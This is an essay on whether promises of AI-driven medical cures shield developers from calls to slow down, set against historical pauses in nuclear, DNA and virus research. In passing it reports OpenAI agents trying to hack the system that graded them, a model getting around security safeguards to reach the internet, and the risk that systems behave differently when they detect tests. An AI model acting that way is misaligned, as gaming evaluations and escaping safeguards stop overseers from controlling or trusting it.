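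Nuclear power became useful. The United States built nearly 100 reactors, which supply about a fifth of its electricity, and doctors around the world use isotopes from reactors in tens of millions of scans a year. But nuclear power never became too cheap to meter. Pell (2023) reports in *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives* that the cost of expanding the Vogtle plant in Georgia most recently rose from $14 billion to more than $30 billion.

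Uranium miners and people living near Chernobyl bore much of the harm from nuclear power. But coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity, and Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. Strauss was wrong about the price, but countries that turned away from nuclear power and burned more coal may have lost lives as a result. A technology's failure to deliver what was promised is therefore weak evidence that holding it back was wise.

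### Digging canals with nuclear explosives

Project Plowshare, the AEC's programme for using nuclear explosions in engineering, shows more clearly how scientists offered a benefit as a reason against restraint. In June 1957 American diplomats in London were seeking a temporary halt to hydrogen bomb tests. On 24 June three physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills, told Eisenhower that they knew how to make a "clean" bomb with 95 per cent less radioactive fallout. They strongly implied that finishing it would take another four or five years of tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957). The federation's members at Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, worried that people could read this as an "oblique attack" on the American disarmament proposals.

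Fallout was a leading public objection to nuclear testing, so a clean bomb would have addressed the critics' concern directly. But developing one required more of the tests they wanted to stop. Pachocki's defensive case for training much smarter AI models has the same structure. He may still be right, since testing can make a technology safer, but nobody can check such a promise without first taking some of the risk.

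The laboratories could also argue that nuclear explosives would dig canals and harbours. In 1958 Robert Cutler, an aide to Eisenhower, wrote to the president that he had left out "one very important reason" when arguing for clean weapons the night before. *Memorandum for Eisenhower From Cutler* (Cutler, 1958) lists bringing water to deserts, freeing oil from rock, opening mines and cutting canals through mountains. Cutler already wanted the weapons and added these engineering benefits to strengthen his case.

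The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing anyway, from 31 October 1958 until September 1961. Barletta quotes a secret government history that describes the staff of Teller's laboratory at Livermore as "fighting desperately" for ways to resume, including Plowshare. The test ban treaty of 1963 still allowed underground explosions, and American tests continued for almost 30 more years. Barletta partly credits the promise of clean bombs with averting a total ban. Disputes over inspection probably mattered at least as much, because the two sides couldn't agree on how to tell a distant underground test from an earthquake.

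Plowshare carried out 27 tests between December 1961 and May 1973, according to the Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*. Its engineers designed the first, Gnome, to contain its radiation underground, but radioactive material escaped through the shaft within minutes. Sedan, in 1962, dropped fallout 200 miles downwind. The AEC also planned to blast a harbour in Alaska. Officials described the site as far from any human habitation, but an Inupiat community lived 48 kilometres away. Its members organised against the project, and ecologists confirmed that radioactivity passed from lichen to caribou and then to the people who ate them. The harbour was never built, nor was a proposed canal across Central America that might have required up to 30,000 people to leave their homes.

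Natural gas looked like the best commercial prospect. In three tests costing about $82 million, companies and the government used nuclear explosions to break up rock and release gas. The gas contained radioactive tritium, and the companies never sold any. Even 25 years of production would have recovered only 15 to 40 per cent of the investment. Meanwhile, engineers were developing hydraulic fracturing, a safer way to release gas using pressurised fluid. The premise that the frontier technology was needed therefore failed in this case.

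The government had spent more than $770 million on Plowshare when it ended the programme in 1977. By then, the idea of peaceful nuclear explosions had spread. Countries without nuclear weapons feared missing out on the benefits, so they insisted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantee them access, as Gilinsky (2024) explains in *More on nuclear treaties*. India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion, and South Africa used the same rationale to start what became a weapons programme. The people exposed to these dangers had no say in Plowshare and did not benefit from it.

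### The recombinant DNA pause

Research on recombinant DNA, which scientists assemble from the DNA of different organisms, is the main example of a pause followed by large benefits. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was experimenting with genes from a tumour-causing virus. He put the work on hold after a colleague worried that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium found in laboratories and in the human gut. On 26 July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop the riskiest work until an international meeting could assess it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this voluntary moratorium as universally observed.

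The moratorium lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the research under strict rules, while still putting off certain experiments. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* says the meeting voted to continue the ban until the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its guidelines in mid-1976, which would make the pause almost two years long. Seven months is the better figure for the moratorium as a whole, though almost two years is better for scientists whose experiments had to wait for the guidelines.

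The guidelines matched the precautions to the danger. Simple experiments required only standard laboratory practice, while the riskiest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. For some work, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for most of the research. When Martin Cline tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorisation in 1980, the NIH penalised him through his grants.

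Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH, later estimated that recombinant DNA took at least half his time from 1976 to 1978. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the meeting and the committee together set research back by two or three years at most. He thinks much of the trouble was that the 1976 guidelines had no clear process for revision, so officials were slow to relax them as evidence of safety came in. Fredrickson adds that the restrictions made it harder to find out how large the risks were. On these accounts, the pause hindered research less than the slow-moving rules that followed.

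The rules that delayed recombinant DNA research may have done little to delay treatments for patients, as the case of insulin illustrates. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to make human insulin in bacteria using a cloned human gene, which required the highest level of containment. He took his students and equipment to Porton Down, the British germ warfare laboratory, where they tried for a month and failed, as he recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*. Genentech, a new company in California, instead built the gene from chemicals, which the rules restricted less. It succeeded in August 1978, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*.

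American regulators approved the drug in October 1982, a little over eight years after Berg's letter. The scientist who led the review wrote for the Cato Institute that it took five months, compared with an average of 30.5 months for a new drug. That saved about two years, nearly as long as the delay that Walters estimated the guidelines had caused. Meanwhile, insulin from pigs and cattle kept people with diabetes alive, although Genentech says each pound required 23,500 animals. A similar delay to the first treatment for a fatal disease would have been far worse.

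Haemophilia is a harder case. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, clotting factor made from donated blood infected thousands of people with HIV. A genetically engineered version reached the American market in 1992. Walters estimates that it might have arrived in 1989 or 1990 without the pause and the guidelines. That would still have been too late for most of those infected, because manufacturers had begun to heat-treat the blood product by 1985. But if the dates had been slightly different, caution in 1974 could have led to many deaths.

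The dangers of recombinant DNA turned out to be minimal. Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. As far as anyone knows, the pause prevented no disaster, so its critics can fairly count the lost time against it. Walters replies that in 1974 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the risk. The pause could therefore have been reasonable even though it turned out to be unnecessary.

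The national rules may also have kept cities from imposing much stricter ones, by giving them guidelines to copy. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got Harvard and MIT to suspend some experiments while a citizens' board studied the issue. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the council let the work resume in February 1977, under standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

### Making viruses more dangerous to prepare for them

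In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The researchers said knowing the dangerous mutations would help health agencies spot a threatening strain in birds and prepare vaccines early. Critics feared an accident might start a pandemic.

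Critics and defenders of experiments on dangerous, transmissible flu viruses disagreed widely about the risk of a pandemic. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. Ron Fouchier, who made different assumptions about safety precautions, estimated that an accident that spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Today's widely differing estimates of the risk from AI are therefore not unusual.

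Flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in January 2012 and extended it to a year. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The funding pause affected about 20 projects at first, and the NIH soon exempted roughly half of them. An advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small share of this kind of research carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began to review the riskiest proposals one by one.

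The benefits of the risky experiments are hard to trace. Health agencies look for mutations identified in the ferret experiments when they assess new strains, but in 2009 a new flu virus had already spread among people before anyone noticed it in pigs. When COVID-19 appeared, Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. The design relied on a method of stabilising a viral protein that scientists had developed for MERS without making that virus more dangerous. The strongest objection to the risky experiments is therefore that safer research could provide most of the same benefits.

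Scientists still disagree about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but the possibility changed the politics of dangerous research of this kind. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for it in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. He also paused it in the United States until officials wrote a stricter policy, but they missed his 120-day deadline. Six months after the order, he launched the Genesis Mission. His administration therefore accepts that a promised benefit to health can be too small to justify a worldwide risk. It disagrees with those who want to slow AI about whether AI poses such a risk.

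### Cancer and the genome: late, but with little danger

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer. He called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and put men on the moon, and the Genesis Mission's founders later made the same comparisons. A congressional resolution the year before had called for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the country's bicentennial. Instead, the American death rate from cancer rose until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke and partly because of earlier detection and better treatment. In 2003 the head of the National Cancer Institute set a new target of ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015.

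Scientists began the Human Genome Project in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished in 2003, two years early and under budget. The medical benefits have taken much longer. In June 2000, President Bill Clinton said the work would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". More than 20 years later, doctors use genome sequencing to diagnose rare conditions and choose treatments for some cancers, and KJ Muldoon's gene-editing therapy would have been impossible without it. But most people with heart disease or diabetes still receive treatments that depend little on their genomes.

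In both cases the public received useful science later than politicians had suggested, and nobody had to accept a serious new danger to get it. Such overpromising wastes some money and disappoints patients. It does more damage when the promise is a reason for taking a risk. Suppose a country accepts a chance of disaster now because it expects cures in ten years. If the cures take 50, the country will have taken the full risk, and many of the patients it hoped to save will have died before the cures arrive.

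Failures such as the war on cancer are good evidence against promises about disease that come with a deadline, including Amodei's "less than a decade", but they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

### Famous cases are a biased sample

People remember "too cheap to meter" for its failure and Asilomar for its success, but they seldom quote promises that came true without much fuss as promises. American campaigners raised money for years to stop polio, and in 1955 they had a vaccine. Either side can cite this history, because one manufacturer's faulty batches paralysed about 200 people and officials briefly suspended vaccination to check the supply, but the programme then nearly eliminated the disease in the United States.

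A fairer test would be to take every technology whose backers promised great scientific benefits in a given year and count how many produced them. Few of those technologies would have carried a risk of global catastrophe, so the count would still be a poor guide to AI. The cases here are also mostly American, and the historical record doesn't include harm that a pause prevented.

Pauses do give some evidence on the fear that a halt to AI would never end.

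| Pause | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | 2 years 10 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | 7 months | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012–13 | 1 year | The researchers ended it themselves |
| US funding for riskier virus research, 2014–17 | 3 years 2 months | The government began reviewing proposals individually |

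All four pauses ended, but this sample is biased too, because people usually describe a pause that never ends as a ban. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning in the years after Dolly the sheep was born, and still ban it. The table is better evidence that a pause can end when somebody has a plan for ending it. Berg's letter called for a meeting, and the 2014 policy came with a formal review. A pause on AI without a similar arrangement would have less in common with these cases.

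### Where AI differs

Asilomar is a popular model for people who worry about AI, and *The Asilomar Conference* studies it with AI in mind. But the NIH could cut off biologists' funding, a power no agency has over frontier developers. Biology has since come to rely less on federal money. Walters reports that between 1986 and 1995 American industry's spending on health research tripled to $18.6 billion, while federal spending doubled to $13.4 billion. In 2008 Berg warned, in a passage quoted by Portside, that once company scientists begin to dominate a field it will "simply be too late" to agree on rules as biologists did at Asilomar.

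Recombinant DNA research had commercial interests behind it in 1974, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium. But Genentech had not yet been founded, and no large company's value depended on the next experiment. Today, investors in AI companies are paying for models that nobody has trained yet, so a pause would cost powerful people a great deal of money.

Restraint might be easier with AI in one way, because frontier training needs enormous data centres, which are much harder to move or hide than a biology laboratory. Gilbert could fly a whole laboratory across the Atlantic and drive it to Porton Down in a rented car. Rivals are still a problem, though. While Western biologists were observing their moratorium, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that later used genetic engineering in biological weapons.

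AI is also moving much faster. Almost two years passed between Berg's letter and the NIH guidelines. In 2026, AI took only six months to go from solving its first fairly well-known open problem in mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Rules that take two years to write would apply to models that developers had long since replaced, so the lack of a process for revising the rules, which Walters regretted in the 1970s, would do more harm. But if AI really is making discoveries this quickly, seven months without better models could also hold back more science than the seven-month pause did in 1974.

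These technologies differ from AI most in how much harm they could do. Plowshare's fallout mainly threatened people downwind, although the spread of nuclear weapons put many more at risk. The virus experiments are the closest match to AI, since one accident could kill people all over the world, though a pandemic would probably leave most of humanity alive.

Biologists could also measure the hazard they feared by feeding weakened bacteria to animals and checking whether any of the bacteria survived. They relaxed their rules because such tests repeatedly gave reassuring results. AI researchers have no equally direct test of whether a system more capable than they are will stay under human control, and a system that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

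## Whether the promise shields developers from calls to slow down

In 1957, three physicists told Eisenhower that more nuclear tests would produce a clean bomb. Their promise addressed the public's main objection to testing, which was fallout. Critics of AI companies, by contrast, accuse executives of rhetorical insulation, which means that they often use the promise of cures to deflect objections to AI without answering them.

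People can use the promise of faster science to deflect calls to slow down even when they sincerely believe in it. Someone who expects AI to end cancer may bring that up whenever anyone mentions danger, and never discuss the danger itself. Someone who cares only about the share price may still be right that a particular delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei means what he writes. But he thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, sees sincere worry "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and argues that people, himself included, routinely hide such conflicts from themselves. If he is right, even Amodei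 may not know which motive is stronger, so it is better to judge a promise by how the speaker uses it.

Four questions help to distinguish insulation from a fair argument:

1. Does the promise answer the objection? If a critic says that an AI system might escape control, a cure for cancer is a good reply only if the speaker weighs it against that risk.
2. Does it have dates and conditions? Nobody can ever show that "AI could one day cure cancer" is false.
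3. Does failure have consequences? The developer might lose money, for example, if the cure didn't arrive.
4. Does the promise appear mainly when somebody proposes restraint?

The most important question is whether the promise answers the objection. A vague promise with no penalty for failure deserves less weight, but the person making it isn't necessarily dodging the objection. The timing of a promise is weaker evidence of dodging, since people naturally mention benefits when somebody proposes to delay them. A company would look more suspicious if it talked about cures whenever a bill came up and did little about disease the rest of the time. The OpenAI Foundation's medical grants are some evidence that OpenAI isn't doing this.

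### What the critics object to

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, writes that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", an idea so abstract and all-powerful that people give it priority over every other way of solving a problem. Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate. He said that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change, and on this reasoning AGI has the best chance of solving it. AI Now points out that earlier enthusiasts for technical fixes at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem.

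This criticism fits Schmidt and Altman's suggestion that ten gigawatts of computing power might cure cancer. It fits Amodei less well, because *Machines of Loving Grace* sets out the steps from AI to cures. AI Now also argues that the mythology of AGI hides how shallow current models are. That argument has become less convincing, because general models have since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

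The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender worry more about what the promise distracts people from. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call AGI a convenient way for technology executives to avoid accountability while they collect billions in investment and public money. They give the example of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who suggested that AI could solve the state's traffic and homelessness. They advise readers who hear such claims to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to paper over.

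People who are mainly worried about present harms are right that a cure in 2036 is no answer to someone whom an AI system harms today. But their complaint does little to support a pause on frontier training, because such a pause would leave today's systems in use. They need rules on how companies use existing models.

Gary Marcus and Arianna Huffington dispute the promise's accuracy. Besides the medical objections about trials and missing data, Huffington cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of chronic disease and premature death comes from how people live rather than their genes. She concludes that AI can't cure all disease while ignoring human nature. This doesn't quite follow, since statins and the newer weight-loss drugs help people whose illness is due in large part to their habits. Marcus quotes a sharper question from the journalist Charlotte Alter, who suggests that when Amodei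 says AI "can" cure cancer, he means only that it may one day be possible.

A forecast of faster science can be accurate and still shield a developer from calls to slow down, if the developer uses it to avoid discussing them. An inaccurate forecast can still be part of an honest attempt to weigh harms against benefits.

Many advocates of a slowdown or pause accept that the benefits are large. Sutskever expects AI to cure diseases, Pierson is certain it will help to cure cancer, and Aguirre calls slower cures "a real cost". A developer gains nothing by repeating the promise to people who already believe much of it, so it has to argue about the risk.

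These groups of critics also need different answers. If a company's model found a drug for Alzheimer's disease next year, Marcus would have less to criticize, but someone who fears losing control of very capable systems might be more worried.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists who study expectations in science have described how a promise can bind people who never made it. In the 1990s Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, called this the promise-requirement cycle. It starts when researchers promise that a technology will do something valuable. If funders and officials accept the promise, they put it on their agenda and give the researchers money and some protection from criticism while they work. The researchers then have to deliver, and other people have to change their plans to fit.

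Moore's law is a well-known example of a forecast that came true partly because an industry worked to meet it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a future co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. He later changed the interval to two years. Chipmakers came to treat the forecast as a schedule, because each expected to lose to its rivals if it fell behind.

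The promise of faster science creates similar requirements. Rival developers have to keep up with whichever company seems closest to the goal. Governments have to make sure their country isn't last, as the executive order on the Genesis Mission shows. And people who want to slow AI down, though they never promised cures, have to explain how patients will get them.

The promise of faster science can protect a developer by moving the burden of proof from the company that wants to take a risk to the people who object. This is partly fair, since anyone who proposes a delay should say what would be lost by waiting. But the company should also have to show that the cures would come later without the next model.

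Such protection can last for years without results. AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent a billion dollars. Its backers hoped for general advances in AI and new military capabilities, and feared that Japan would achieve them first. According to AI Now, the programme did not meet even its own goals.

The cycle also constrains developers. Amodei gave investors a deadline in November, so they can ask him every year about progress on the cures.

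### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei's two essays on pacing the frontier, from September and November 2026, are a good test because he combines the promise with a call for restraint. The September essay opens with his forecast of cures in five to ten years. He writes that he feels the urgency personally because his father died and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then turns to the risks and concludes that the industry has to slow down.

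Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

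He describes the benefit and the danger, and accepts that the danger is a reason to take more time, so he isn't using the promise to deflect calls to slow down.

The promise itself is weaker because, although it has a date, neither Amodei nor Anthropic promises to do anything if that date is missed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, and says Amodei asserts this potential more than he argues for it. That is a little harsh, since Amodei had argued for it at length in 2024. But Amodei doesn't say in the opening of either essay how much later the cures would come if the industry took his advice, which readers need to know to weigh the cures against the advice.

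Altman agreed with Amodei the same day. In a reply reproduced in the blogger Manton Reece's post, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports him as saying that putting more emphasis on safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Elon Musk was also favourable, while Hassabis was more cautious. The White House pushed back, and Goertzel reports that Beijing called the proposal fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook".

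On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. It had already begun working with the outside evaluators that Amodei promised in September.

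Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Shares move for many reasons, but investors clearly did not see the delay as a disaster.

### How small the slowdown is

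The table compares Lifland's median estimates for Anthropic's measures with those for the longer wait that Amodei wants. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers keep using these periods as AI takes over more of its own development.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay, according to Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone one training run by six weeks | Anthropic has done it | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
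| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Anthropic is trying it | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | Amodei wants it in law | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all office work |

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up half of its lead, but it would hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, because research would continue in the meantime.

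In September, Häggström, the mathematician who rejected Bostrom's case for speed, compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, corrects that figure to 85 and says that the driver needs to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from AI that nobody can control. If developers waited 14 days for each generation and made no progress during the waits, people would gain 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, since he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally.

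Anthropic's defenders answer that stopping alone could make things worse. In a discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader supposed that things had an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic won the race and 60 per cent if somebody else did. On those numbers, dropping out would be a mistake. But the reader chose the numbers, and in doing so assumed that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals.

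Another reader asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to move its computing power to later stages anyway. Outside evaluators could check this, but Karpf doubts that they will be independent enough. Banks have supervisors in their offices because the government requires it, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron while earning large fees from the company.

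Even this small slowdown would lead to more deaths if Amodei's promise about disease is right. If AI would prevent half of the world's 60 million deaths a year, and the training delay made the cures arrive two or three days late, roughly 160,000 to 250,000 more people would die. Amodei chose the delay anyway, so he can't believe that saving patients sooner outweighs every other consideration. He and Lifland disagree about how much delay is worthwhile.

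### Whether the benefits rule out a pause

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: AI's benefits, the threat from authoritarian states, and his confidence that developers can build AI safely. In his November essay, he adds that Anthropic would stop if it lost that confidence. By his own account, then, the promised cures would not justify continuing if safe development were impossible.

Citing AI's benefits does little to answer Lifland's proposal to pause and negotiate with China, because he doesn't deny that they are great. To use them against Lifland's plan, Amodei would have to estimate how long it would delay them and how much risk the extra time would remove. Amodei wrote in September that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits. That is true of a permanent ban, but a temporary pause would only postpone them. The charge of rhetorical insulation fits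 Amodei best here, because he treats a delay as a total loss.

Amodei originally objected to a pause because he thought the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying, a reason unrelated to medicine. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, so the same reasoning supports taking more time.

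Amodei's case against a pause then rests mostly on his argument about China and his confidence about safety. The argument about China is weaker against Lifland's plan, which aims at an international agreement, and Lifland doesn't share Amodei's confidence about safety. If Lifland is right about safety, the benefits aren't enough to justify rejecting a pause.

Later the same day, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman. They say that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments, and that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But what existing models do isn't a reason to build smarter ones. Altman and Brockman needed to explain what patients would lose without the next generation of models.

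Altman and Brockman do propose limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and they want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each new threshold. But the limits would change over time, which Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point until OpenAI names a threshold and says who could stop it from crossing one. OpenAI's record is a little better than his criticism suggests. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that it delayed training its most powerful models in September after one got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

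### Lobbying, testimony and lawsuits

If developers use the promise as a shield, we would expect them to cite cures when they oppose particular laws, but clear cases are hard to find. Hanna and Bender give the closest example, the ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. They write that promises of AGI helped motivate the ban, but they don't quote a lobbyist or member of Congress who defended it on those grounds. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 that July, so any protection the promise provided was weak.

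Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reported in September 2026 that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Altman welcomed outside evaluators a few days later, which is hard to reconcile with those efforts. But Axios doesn't mention OpenAI using science as an argument against the audits, so its report is better evidence that OpenAI is inconsistent than that the promise of faster science shields it from calls to slow down.

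Executives have also made the promise while asking for regulation. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, and at the same hearing he suggested that a government agency should license the most capable models. Lawsuits aren't a good example of the promise shielding developers either, because AI companies defending themselves against copyright claims have mainly argued that training is fair use, which doesn't depend on AI helping to cure disease.

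The bluntest version of this argument is from Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm backs many AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and described preventable deaths from such delay as a form of murder. He doesn't weigh those deaths against any that a slowdown might prevent, and "any" covers even a week's delay. This is a clear example of using the promise to shield developers from calls to slow down, but it appears in a manifesto rather than in testimony against a bill.

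The critics therefore have better evidence about how people argue in essays and interviews than about how companies have defeated laws. Lobbyists do much of their work in private, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that they don't use the promise of faster science to oppose laws. Officials who have given reasons for not slowing down, including Bessent, have usually talked about China.

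### Whether the promise has persuaded the public

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. The heads of the leading companies had by then been promising cures for years, so if those promises were meant to make people want AI sooner, they have failed with most people.

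The result doesn't mean that people disbelieve the promise. Pierson expects AI to help cure cancer and would still have answered "too fast". Others may think the cures are fantasy, or may be worried about their jobs and not thinking about medicine. The poll also doesn't show how people would have answered if they had never heard the promise, and the figure might have been even higher than 64 per cent.

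Pollsters could test whether the promise makes people less willing to slow AI down by asking three groups about the speed of AI and about a specific measure such as a six-month pause. The first group would see nothing beforehand, the second would read a typical promise about curing disease, and the third would read the promise together with an estimate of how long the pause would delay the cures. If the second group opposed the pause more than the first, but the third did not, that would suggest that the promise works by leaving out how long the delay would be.

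A promise can also protect developers when most of the public doesn't believe it, as long as investors and officials do. Investors paid $81 billion for shares in Anthropic nine days after its video about ending four kinds of disease. Many of them were probably buying a fast-growing software business and would have done so without the video.
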